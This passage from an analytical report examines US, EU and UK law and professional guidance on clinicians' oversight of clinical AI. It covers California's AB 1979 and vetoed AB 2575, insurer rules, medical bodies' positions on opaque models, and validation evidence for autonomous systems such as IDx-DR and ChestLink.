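Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be sold, but only as a device. Unless the device is low-risk, its maker will usually need FDA's permission first. The maker can get permission by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or by submitting fuller evidence that it is safe and effective. Neither route requires an interpretable model. A developer who cannot or does not want to explain a model therefore has to satisfy FDA that it works.

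The regulatory route determines how strong a device maker's evidence of performance must be. A maker that relies on equivalence to an existing device may not have to show that patients do better when clinicians use the product. Still, federal device law lets evidence of performance make up for a lack of transparency, which the EU's AI Act will not allow.

None of the exemption's four criteria sets a minimum level of accuracy. A simple score that any doctor can follow may predict badly and still avoid FDA review, leaving clinicians to catch its errors. The validation results that FDA wants developers to disclose would help, if clinicians read them. The criteria also do not control how the software is used after it is sold, so a developer can sell software designed for independent review to a hospital where clinicians have no time to do that review.

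The FDA has authorised some devices to give a result without a clinician's interpretation, so a clinician does not necessarily make the decision even when AI is regulated as a medical device. The FDA has addressed generative AI in a separate discussion paper.

### Federal rules on discrimination and transparency

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule is well suited to tools like a calculator the Californian committee describes, which predicted that Black and Latino patients were less likely than similar white patients to have a successful vaginal birth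 after a caesarean. As a result, doctors performed more caesareans on Black and Latino patients.

The committee also describes a tool from the health care company Optum, for which a list of inputs is less useful. The tool used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the tool rated them as lower-risk than equally sick white patients. A model can make this mistake without using race as an input, so a hospital that checked only the inputs might find nothing wrong, even though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

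Another 2024 rule covers certified health-record software. From January 2025, it required developers to let users see certain facts about the predictive models they supplied, including each model's purpose, inputs, training data, and measures of validity and fairness. It did not require an explanation of individual outputs. The rule mattered because many models come from these developers. The California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) cites 2023 survey data showing that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those used models from their health-record supplier.

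In December 2025 the federal health department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider deregulation. Without them, hospitals would depend more on what they could negotiate with suppliers and on state law.

### How California settled on "reasonable steps"

In California, only a licensed human may practise medicine. AI may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Physicians may use it as a tool, but they must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. These rules did not settle how far a hospital could let software influence its clinicians' decisions.

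California Assembly Member Mia Bonta introduced AB 1979, a bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, in February 2026. The 9 April version prohibited hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "replace the use of professional judgment" by licensed staff. The ban covered duties such as assessing patients, educating them and handing over their care. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and insurers said the wording was so vague that it would effectively ban AI from health care. The California Medical Association objected that the bill would rule out tools for summarising records or detecting deterioration early, even under a physician's supervision.

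That was probably an exaggeration, because a supervised tool does not obviously replace anyone's judgment. But the wording left doubt. If a doctor used to estimate sepsis risk herself and now reads a score, a lawyer could argue that the software has either replaced her judgment or informed it.

The Assembly changed the text on 23 April. The new text would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of a decision support system. It would also have required them to ensure that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on such an output. A hospital whose doctors approved every output without reading it would have broken this requirement, even if the doctors were free to disagree. Each violation could have led to a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

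This version came closest to requiring real review, but it would have been hard to enforce. A hospital can record that a doctor clicked "approve" but not what she was thinking. The ban on relying "solely" on an output was also easy to satisfy, since a doctor who had glanced at the chart could say she had considered something else.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the Senate's amendments of 2 July removed both requirements. The amended bill instead requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with this duty on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's hospital association had opposed the July text unless legislators amended it further, but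 its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the final version.

A hospital does not necessarily break the final law when a doctor approves every output without reading it, provided the hospital took reasonable steps to leave her free to disagree. The law does not define those steps, but they could plausibly include giving doctors enough time for each case, adopting a protocol that allows exceptions, and not disciplining doctors for disagreeing with a model.

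Enforcement against hospitals is also weak. The July text specified penalties for hospitals and clinics as well as physicians. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction against unlicensed practice. The new section sets no specific penalty for a hospital that gives its staff no real choice, though regulators keep their existing powers.

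A separate, stricter part of the law bars hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. It makes no exception for systems that outperform clinicians. For example, a hospital could not use software to guide an unlicensed assistant through an assessment that only a nurse may carry out. Automated reminders and other messages that need no professional judgment remain legal.

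Bonta supported her bill with a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. She took this as evidence that human oversight alone is not enough. The experiment is a good reason to test models, but it gives weaker support for a duty to preserve clinicians' judgment, because the clinicians could have disagreed with the model and still did worse. SB 503, which Newsom signed at the same time, addresses models more directly by requiring developers and deployers of clinical decision support to reduce bias and keep documentation, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

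### The vetoed right to override

AB 1979 would help a nurse like Melissa Beebe, who followed a sepsis alert she doubted, only if she knew she could refuse and did not expect to be punished for refusing. Assembly Member Liz Ortega's AB 2575 addressed both conditions.

The proposed law would have required hospitals to give everyone who used a decision support system certain information about it, including a notice that staff providing direct care were authorised to override its output. Staff could have overridden it if they judged this appropriate for the patient, or if the standard of care or the law required it. Employers could not have punished workers solely for overriding an output or for relying on one, and workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Protecting both choices was sensible, since protecting only overrides might have encouraged staff to reject good advice.

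The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override the system.

Opponents said the bill was too broad and would cover basic medication alerts and long-established scoring tools. The University of California estimated that the bill would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly because it would have to get detailed information from suppliers about every system and audit it annually. That is a serious objection to the disclosure rules, but telling staff they may override an output would cost very little. This notice also looks harmless by the hospitals' own account, since the opponents wrote in the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a letter to state senators, that providers do not use AI to make care decisions.

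The ban on retaliation was harder to draft. When a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) discussed the bill in April, there was concern that the ban might shield workers from any professional accountability. Legislators then amended the bill to say that workers still had to meet the standard of care and exercise independent judgment. The California Hospital Association nevertheless says the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". That description omits the word "solely" and the amendment. A hospital could probably still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, whether or not she had overridden a model.

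Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. Holland & Knight reports that he praised its aims and urged legislators to return to the subject. Californian hospitals will still have a duty under AB 1979 to preserve clinicians' judgment, but that bill does not require them to tell clinicians about that duty and has no retaliation rule of its own. A nurse punished for overriding an AI system would have to rely on the state's general protections for health workers who raise concerns about patient safety.

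### Why insurers face stricter rules

Several states require a clinician to take part when a health insurer decides whether to pay for care. SB 1120, a 2024 California law, prohibits insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary, as BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) explains. A licensed physician or other licensed professional must make that decision. Washington's SB 5395 allows AI to assist if it takes account of the patient's individual condition and the insurer periodically reviews its performance, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

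| Law | Who must comply | What the clinician's role must be |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health plans and insurers | A licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | The medical director personally reviews denials based on medical necessity |
| Washington SB 5395 | Insurers, benefit managers and public employees' plans | A licensed or qualified professional makes the final decision to deny, delay or limit care |
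| California AB 1979 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Clinicians keep the ability to exercise independent judgment |

The insurance laws require a clinician to act, while AB 1979 requires only that a clinician be able to act. One reason for the difference is that legislators can tell which insurer mistakes they most want to prevent. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, and it saves the insurer money. Arizona and Washington therefore focus on denials and other adverse decisions, which leaves insurers free to automate approvals.

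At the bedside, neither giving nor withholding treatment is safe by default. Fluids might have harmed Hart's patient, but withholding them from another patient with sepsis could be fatal. Clinical decisions are also far more numerous, and many cannot wait for a formal review. A law requiring formal review of every output would delay treatment, including treatment the model had recommended correctly.

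The insurance laws do not ensure careful review. Arizona's law comes closest, because the medical director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But a director with hundreds of files may sign most after a quick look, and that would be hard for an outsider to prove.

Psychotherapy is the main area of treatment in which states have restricted AI more directly. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy, and that Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI mental health chatbots. Utah, which has also allowed a trial of autonomous prescribing, permits these chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots,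 because he considered it too broad.

### Could federal law override the states?

In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Donald Trump promised "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". A president can order federal agencies to challenge state laws in court but cannot repeal those laws by executive order. To override a state law, the federal government needs an act of Congress or a valid rule made under one. National Law Review reported in October 2026 that federal bills on insurers' use of AI were still pending, and it expected new legislation on AI in psychotherapy in 2027.

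Federal device law already prevents states from imposing certain requirements on a device that differ from or add to FDA's. The duty to preserve clinicians' judgment in AB 1979 would probably survive a challenge on this ground, because it governs how hospitals treat their staff rather than how developers design software. The ban on AI performing licensed functions independently is more vulnerable. If FDA had authorised a device to diagnose a disease without a clinician, its maker could argue that California was overruling that decision. California could answer that it was regulating the practice of medicine, as states traditionally do. No court has ruled on the question, because the law is not yet in force.

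ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, largely prevents states from regulating health plans in which the employer pays medical claims with its own money. Many American workers belong to such plans. SB 1120 may therefore not entitle a Californian on one of these plans to a clinician's decision, although it would entitle someone with ordinary insurance to one.

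## What do medical bodies and ethics documents ask of clinicians?

European and American law leave much of a clinician's everyday conduct to the medical profession, which has written its own guidance on AI. The bodies behind this guidance differ in power. American state medical boards can discipline doctors, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises them. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Three other bodies can only set out what they consider good practice: the American Medical Association (AMA); the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine; and the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national associations. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments, developers and health services.

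Medical bodies and ethics documents all call for people to remain responsible for care that involves AI. They offer much less guidance on what a clinician should do when an opaque model has a better record than the clinician.

### Who decides

The WMA has the strictest rule. WMA (2025), adopted in October to replace a 2019 statement, calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect care. The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to review every output. The WMA asks only that other professionals be "adequately consulted". Under this rule, Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson who refused to give fluids, could have objected, but the decision would still have been the physician's.

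The rule that a physician must review every output would be hard to follow literally. A sepsis alert that goes to a nurse first can change a patient's care before any physician sees it. The WMA also accepts that AI "may perform independently" in certain well-defined tasks, under human accountability, but does not explain how this fits with the rule.

The AMA is more flexible. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an "assistive tool" and not make decisions autonomously, according to the AMA. But *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the delegates also want autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". Direction is looser than review, since a physician could direct a tool to adjust a patient's insulin overnight without approving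 each dose. The delegates also asked the AMA to study how regulators might license such tools.

Two months later, in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA asked physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that it is not essential everywhere. In this framework, technology processes more of the information, while physicians "remain responsible" for weighing competing risks and for decisions that reflect a patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. The AMA is less flexible about insurers, and opposes their using AI in place of a physician's review when deciding what to cover.

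The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) holds that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making and should be "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", as quoted in ecancer's *AI tech should augment physician decision making not replace it*. The college kept this position in a 2026 ethics paper, which Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) summarises. The paper argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic relationship. A more accurate model would not weaken these reasons, but they support having a physician discuss treatment with a patient more strongly than they support having one read every scan.

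The ACP also worries about deskilling, the loss of diagnostic skill among clinicians who rely on AI, especially trainees. This worry may grow as models improve, since clinicians will have fewer reasons to practise without them. The WMA shares the concern and wants hospitals to offer refresher training so that staff can override a system or do essential work when it fails.

WHO has less of a stake in physicians' authority than physicians' associations do, but its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, still says people should stay in control of medical decisions. It refers to humans in general, so the person in control need not be a physician. WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other kinds of data, warns that clinicians may overlook errors or improperly leave difficult choices to a model.

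The two bodies most closely involved in disciplining doctors focus on responsibility. Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates whom the GMC regulates are "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and treats a failure to apply human judgement to any output as a breach of professional duty. It recommends that medical boards scrutinise doctors more closely the nearer a tool comes to practising medicine.

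Neither statement gives a doctor any power over an employer. If a hospital requires staff to follow an alert, the doctor is responsible for a decision that the hospital has largely made. The GMC says that a doctor who thinks a system may endanger patients should raise the concern through the usual channels. That could lead the hospital to change the system, but probably not before the doctor has to treat the patient.

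### What the clinician must understand

| Body | What the clinician needs to understand | What evidence the tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB | The tool's design, training data and outputs, and roughly how it reached a recommendation | Enough for the physician to assess its reliability |
| WMA | More as the clinical risk and the tool's autonomy increase | Real-world validation before widespread use, then continuous monitoring |
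| AMA | Enough to make sound decisions, which may include data sources and the strength of the evidence | For autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, auditable data on safety and efficacy |
| GMC | The limits of their own competence, and any uncertainties and limitations to discuss with patients | A matter for the device regulator |

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says that "black box" algorithms may greatly benefit patients and "should not be disallowed outright". In its view, doctors need not explain each step, but they should offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and say why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

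It is hard to see how a doctor could interpret the output of a truly opaque model. A saliency map could show a radiologist which part of a scan influenced the output, but not why. A doctor under pressure to interpret the output might give a plausible but false explanation. Defending a decision is more realistic, because the doctor can cite the patient's symptoms, other test results and the model's track record.

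When nobody can fully explain a system used in life-and-death decisions, the WMA's sliding scale requires "additional safeguards and oversight" instead of a full explanation. The WMA does not name these safeguards, so hospitals' measures could range from a second reader to an extra paragraph in training slides. WHO's 2021 guidance calls for explanations suited to their recipients. It acknowledges a possible trade-off between explainability and accuracy but gives no rule for settling it.

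### What evidence of accuracy the tool needs

Neither the WMA nor the AMA sets a minimum accuracy for AI or asks for a comparison with clinicians. Without that comparison, a hospital that knows its model catches 90% of cancers may not know whether its radiologists catch more.

Other bodies give the job of checking accuracy to hospitals and regulators. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published recommendations for hospitals that use AI. According to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, the recommendations call for continual testing and monitoring, with more frequent checks where the risk to patients is greater. The Joint Commission had not made them a condition of accreditation, but Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in the article, thought it might be moving that way.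 Accreditation matters because hospitals generally depend on it to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes.

Major hospital systems told Cohen that properly vetting one complex algorithm could cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not pay that. They could go without AI, even where specialists are scarce and it might help most, or use it with little vetting. In the second case, a bedside clinician would be the main safeguard against a model that nobody had tested on local patients. Cohen prefers more central evaluation, with hospitals sharing what they learn.

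The UK may do more of this centrally. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of the commission's main proposals to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation only after performing well in practice. Regulators would monitor it for as long as it was in use. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations.

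The proposal links supervision to evidence more directly than the professional statements do, since a model with a good record would operate with less supervision. Clinicians' authority over the model could nevertheless remain the same at every stage.

### When the opaque model has the better record

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but an opaque model rates it as probably malignant. The model has been right more often than dermatologists on similar photographs. The WMA gives the dermatologist final authority, and the ACP tells her to use independent judgement. Neither says whether good judgement means trusting the model here.

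The WMA comes close to an answer by ranking human needs and wellbeing above "technological capabilities or performance metrics". But the metric in this example is the share of cancers caught, and catching a cancer serves the patient's wellbeing. The AMA wants physicians to intervene when technology fails an individual patient, but the dermatologist cannot tell whether it has failed this patient until the biopsy comes back.

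The FSMB has the most detailed rule. A clinician who follows the model needs a rationale of her own, because simply doing what the AI recommends may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If she rejects its recommendation, she must document why and be prepared to defend herself if the patient comes to harm. Her reason should generally be that following the model would have fallen below the standard of care.

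That last condition favours following the model more than the rest of the guidance does. The dermatologist may think a biopsy unnecessary, but she could hardly argue that taking one would be substandard care, so under the FSMB's wording she should probably take it. The condition is less helpful when the model recommends something risky, such as major surgery, because competent doctors could defend either choice.

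A clinician might give the model's record as her rationale for following it: "It is right more often than I am on moles like this." That may show that following the model meets the standard of care. But the FSMB also expects an interpretation of how the model reached its output, which the record does not provide. Medical boards will have to decide how much that omission matters. FSMB (2026) has since formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, with particular attention to tools that work with "limited or no direct physician supervision".

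British guidance leaves the same gap. The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) asks how far professionals should "rely on, question, or entirely ignore" an AI recommendation, and finds little guidance for users in the UK. The Care Quality Commission inspects general practices in England, and its *GP mythbuster 109* requires their use of AI to comply with the regulations and good clinical governance. These requirements cover how a practice manages AI, but not whether a GP should believe a particular score.

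Doctors seem to favour their own judgement over AI's. According to Pulse Today, only 1% of doctors in an Alan Turing Institute survey said they would follow the AI's judgement if they disagreed with it. GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 doctors, of whom 29% had used AI in the previous year. Most were therefore predicting how they would behave with a tool they had not recently used. They may also have pictured a less accurate model than the dermatologist's.

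The public may not agree with them. The Health Foundation, a British charity, held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York as part of the UK commission's research. The participants made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Both demands are easy to meet as long as oversight does not make care less accurate. The published principles do not specify which should take priority if a clinician's review introduces errors.

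The silence may come from the idea behind the word "augmented", which the AMA, ACP and WMA all prefer to "artificial". If a physician with AI always did better than either alone, the physician could keep the final decision without reducing accuracy. Experiments are needed to test whether that is true. The WMA suggests a useful way to collect evidence by tracking AI recommendations against clinicians' final decisions. A hospital that also recorded patient outcomes could find out whether its doctors' overrides were helping.

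### Responsibility without the means to question

Critics say it is unfair to hold clinicians responsible for outputs they cannot question. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that an opaque system leaves a clinician to choose between blind compliance and complete rejection, and that making clinicians carry the whole liability for such systems is unsustainable. MDDUS, a medical defence organisation, likewise says in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that AI should not "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it". MDDUS has a stake because its members are those doctors, but the complaint is reasonable.

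One reply is that doctors are responsible for choosing to use a tool and for what happens next, but not for the tool's inner workings. The FSMB roughly agrees, saying that a physician who "chooses to use AI" accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to it. This works when a doctor opens a diagnostic app on her own initiative, but it works badly when a hospital gives every patient a risk score on arrival, because the doctor didn't choose the score and, under the FSMB's guidance, cannot ignore it.

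Most of the other bodies respond by dividing responsibility among several parties. The GMC expects those who create, test and update a technology to remain responsible for that work after doctors start using it. The WMA wants liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone", but it also insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". These two positions are compatible if the WMA means that the physician is professionally accountable for the decision while courts divide the cost of compensation among the parties, but it does not say so.

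HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the UK commission takes a more practical approach: it wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls. This could keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For example, a contract could require a manufacturer to report a fall in accuracy that a doctor on a single ward would be unlikely to notice, but it could not help the doctor judge whether a particular output is wrong.

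Few cases have yet tested how regulators will treat individual clinicians. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports six AI-related complaints about five British doctors in the first half of 2026, and one referral to the Nursing and Midwifery Council so far that year. The numbers might be low because little harm has occurred, or because patients do not know when AI was used in their care.

### What patients should be told

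Medical bodies broadly favour telling patients about AI but differ on how often. The FSMB wants physicians to obtain consent before using an AI tool and to disclose when and how they use it. In its 2026 paper, the ACP leaves more to the physician's judgement but recommends "erring on the side of disclosure". The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI ask for patients to be notified, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and for consent where relevant. Cohen calls this a strong position, since many scholars would not require disclosure every time.

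The FSMB, WMA and GMC also want patients to be told about a system's limitations, and surely one of these is that nobody can explain its output. A doctor could say, "This program flagged your scan as suspicious. It is usually right about scans like yours, but we can't tell why it flagged this one." The statement about accuracy matters as much as the one about opacity, because the WMA would let patients refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment where feasible. A patient who was told only that nobody can explain the model's output might choose that assessment without learning that it was more likely to miss a cancer.

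When a full technical explanation is impractical, the WMA accepts what it calls "consent for governance", in which the patient relies on physicians, institutions and regulators to have checked the system properly. That trust is justified only to the extent that they have, so a hospital that never validated a model on its own patients would have a poor claim to it.

The obligations increase after something goes wrong. Under the UK's statutory duty of candour, a healthcare organisation must tell a patient about a serious safety incident, apologise and give an account of the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque AI can make a meaningful account impossible, and illustrate this with an invented case.

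A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low-risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first. Some hours later she goes into septic shock. Investigators find that she was taking beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, and that the model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. They cannot determine why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the supplier refuses to disclose how the model works.

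Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often do not know why a patient got worse, but they can still examine how they reached their own decisions. With an opaque AI system, the design and the supplier's secrecy prevent that examination. For Ibrahim and Hudson, a meaningful explanation would cover the main features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known error rates for similar patients. They do not expect anyone to recite the model's parameters to the patient.

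A hospital can provide an opaque model's error rates if someone has measured them, but it may be unable to provide the other two. Ibrahim and Hudson, like Rudin, warn against relying uncritically on post hoc methods such as SHAP. Their framework still demands "robust explanatory functionality" for high-risk systems. If post hoc explanations are too unreliable to meet that standard, only interpretable models can meet it.

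The legal duty itself probably does not go that far. It covers known facts, and a hospital could honestly tell the woman that its system had rated her as low-risk, that this had delayed her care and that nobody could fully explain the rating. This would not give her the explanation she wanted. The duty also falls on the organisation, which is fair because it bought the system. Ibrahim and Hudson would also legally require suppliers to provide the means for a full audit after an incident.

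Their case is a stronger argument for interpretability before harm occurs than afterward. A nurse who could see that a normal heart rate was lowering the score might have caught the mistake, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk.

The main objection is that an opaque system may save more patients than one clinicians can interpret. Ibrahim and Hudson take this seriously and do not propose banning opaque systems. They reply that medicine also depends on accountability, autonomy and trust, and that people can question a doctor's reasoning afterwards in a way they cannot question a structurally opaque model. Hatherley and colleagues weaken the second reply by pointing out that experts' explanations of their own reasoning can also be wrong.

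Ibrahim and Hudson also argue that the need for explanation grows with the clinical risk, so an opaque program is harmless if it predicts missed appointments but not if it predicts sepsis. But the value of accuracy also grows with the risk. If a hospital rejected a more accurate sepsis model because it was opaque, some patients might die whose sepsis the model would have detected. The duty of candour would not help their families, because nobody would know which patients they were.

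## When does proven accuracy allow a system to act without a clinician?

Neither the EU nor the United States sets a level of accuracy above which clinical AI may act alone. Regulators decide whether the evidence supports a particular use of a particular system, with or without a clinician. In 2018, the FDA first authorised an AI system to give a diagnostic result without a clinician, for a single eye disease. A few other systems now work alone on similarly narrow tasks. Utah is going further by testing software that renews prescriptions and, since October 2026, also writes new ones.

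### What regulators ask for as proof

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider's instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but it directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which may eventually make declarations easier to compare. Until then, one company could declare sensitivity and another overall accuracy, which can be high even for a useless test.

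A single accuracy threshold for all of medicine would make little sense. Missing one case in ten may be tolerable in a screening test that patients repeat every year, but not in software that decides which patients with chest pain can go home.

Device law works similarly. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, manufacturers must specify and justify a level of clinical evidence that suits the device and its intended purpose. The FDA also judges a device by its intended use, whether the manufacturer submits full evidence or relies on equivalence to an existing device.

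A company can't remove the clinician from a product just because it has done well, since the evidence has to match the intended use. Suppose the company tested a mammography model as an aid to radiologists. The radiologists may have caught some of the model's mistakes, so the good results are for the model and radiologists together. To sell the model for reading mammograms alone, the company would have to claim that as a new use and provide evidence for it.

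### The choice of comparator

Proving that a system is accurate enough to act without a clinician requires a reference standard, which establishes the right answer for each patient, and a comparator, which sets the level of accuracy the system must reach. Suppose biopsies and follow-up show that 100 patients in a study have cancer. A panel of experts finds 95 of them, the average clinician finds 75, the model finds 85, and the average clinician using the model finds 88. All four raise the same number of false alarms.

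The model performs better than the average clinician but worse than the experts. If the hospital's clinicians already have the model, however, on its own it would miss three more cancers than they would using it. In a town with no specialist, the alternative may be no test at all, so even a mediocre model might help.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists two possible comparators that FDA has raised for generative AI: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians are better than the median, so a system that only matched it would be worse for their patients. Digital Health Insights doubts that the "average clinician" standard would settle who is accountable for harm or reassure patients. Neither comparator is a clinician using the tool, which would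 best show what a hospital would lose by removing the clinician.

### The first autonomous diagnostic system

The 2018 system, IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and IDx-DR was meant to let primary care staff do the screening. The technology is now outdated, but it remains the clearest example of what a regulator accepted as proof.

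Abràmoff and colleagues, several of whom had financial ties to the company, published the trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after about four hours of training, so the trial tested the system with the kind of staff who would use it.

For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider images and detailed scans of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The system therefore had to match experts who had better images than it did. The trial did not measure how well primary care doctors or ophthalmologists would have done.

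The researchers preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 900 participants, 819 had results that could be fully analysed.

| System's result | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. The published trial also gives adjusted figures of 87.2% and 90.7%, because the researchers had recruited extra participants likely to have the disease. Both measures passed their thresholds, but the margin of error on sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be slightly below the 85% threshold.

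The system missed about one in eight people with the disease. The FDA could accept that partly because the authorised use is limited. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who decides on treatment, and a negative result means another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the system gives no result. It is not authorised for people who are pregnant, who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or who have had certain eye treatments. It also does not look for other eye diseases. The system can decide alone who needs a specialist, but a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, although the next yearly screening offers another chance to find it.

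FDA's decision also created a device category that later companies could compare their own products to. The agency cleared EyeArt, which can separately flag retinopathy that threatens sight, in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Both also work without a clinician interpreting the images, so autonomy in this field has spread mostly through new devices that do the same narrow task.

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink in Europe for that use, but a hospital must still check that data protection law and national medical law allow it to report these X-rays without a radiologist.

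*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of about 72%, but radiologists may leave a minor finding out of a routine report if the patient's doctor already knows about it, so this figure may understate their ability to detect abnormalities.

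Because of this caution, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images. Including the ten it wrongly cleared, it would have reported 130 X-rays without a radiologist, leaving radiologists to read more than 90% of the total. The ten mistakes are about 8% of those 130, which looks much worse than a sensitivity of 99.1%, though only one of the ten had a critical finding. The error rate was high because nearly three quarters of these patients had abnormal X-rays. It would probably be lower in primary care, where more X-rays are normal.

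### Why an approved figure may not hold locally

The share of the retinopathy system's referrals that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's analysed participants had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of the referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, just under half of the referrals would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

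Sensitivity and specificity can change too. A hospital may use a different camera, treat sicker or healthier patients, or record symptoms differently, and a software update may alter the model.

The Epic sepsis model was much less accurate in an independent test than its developer had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 63% of comparisons, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and random scoring would give 50%.

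At the alert threshold the researchers examined, Epic's original sepsis model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, even though it would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. Epic's newer version would not have helped a hospital that had relied on the original figures without testing them.

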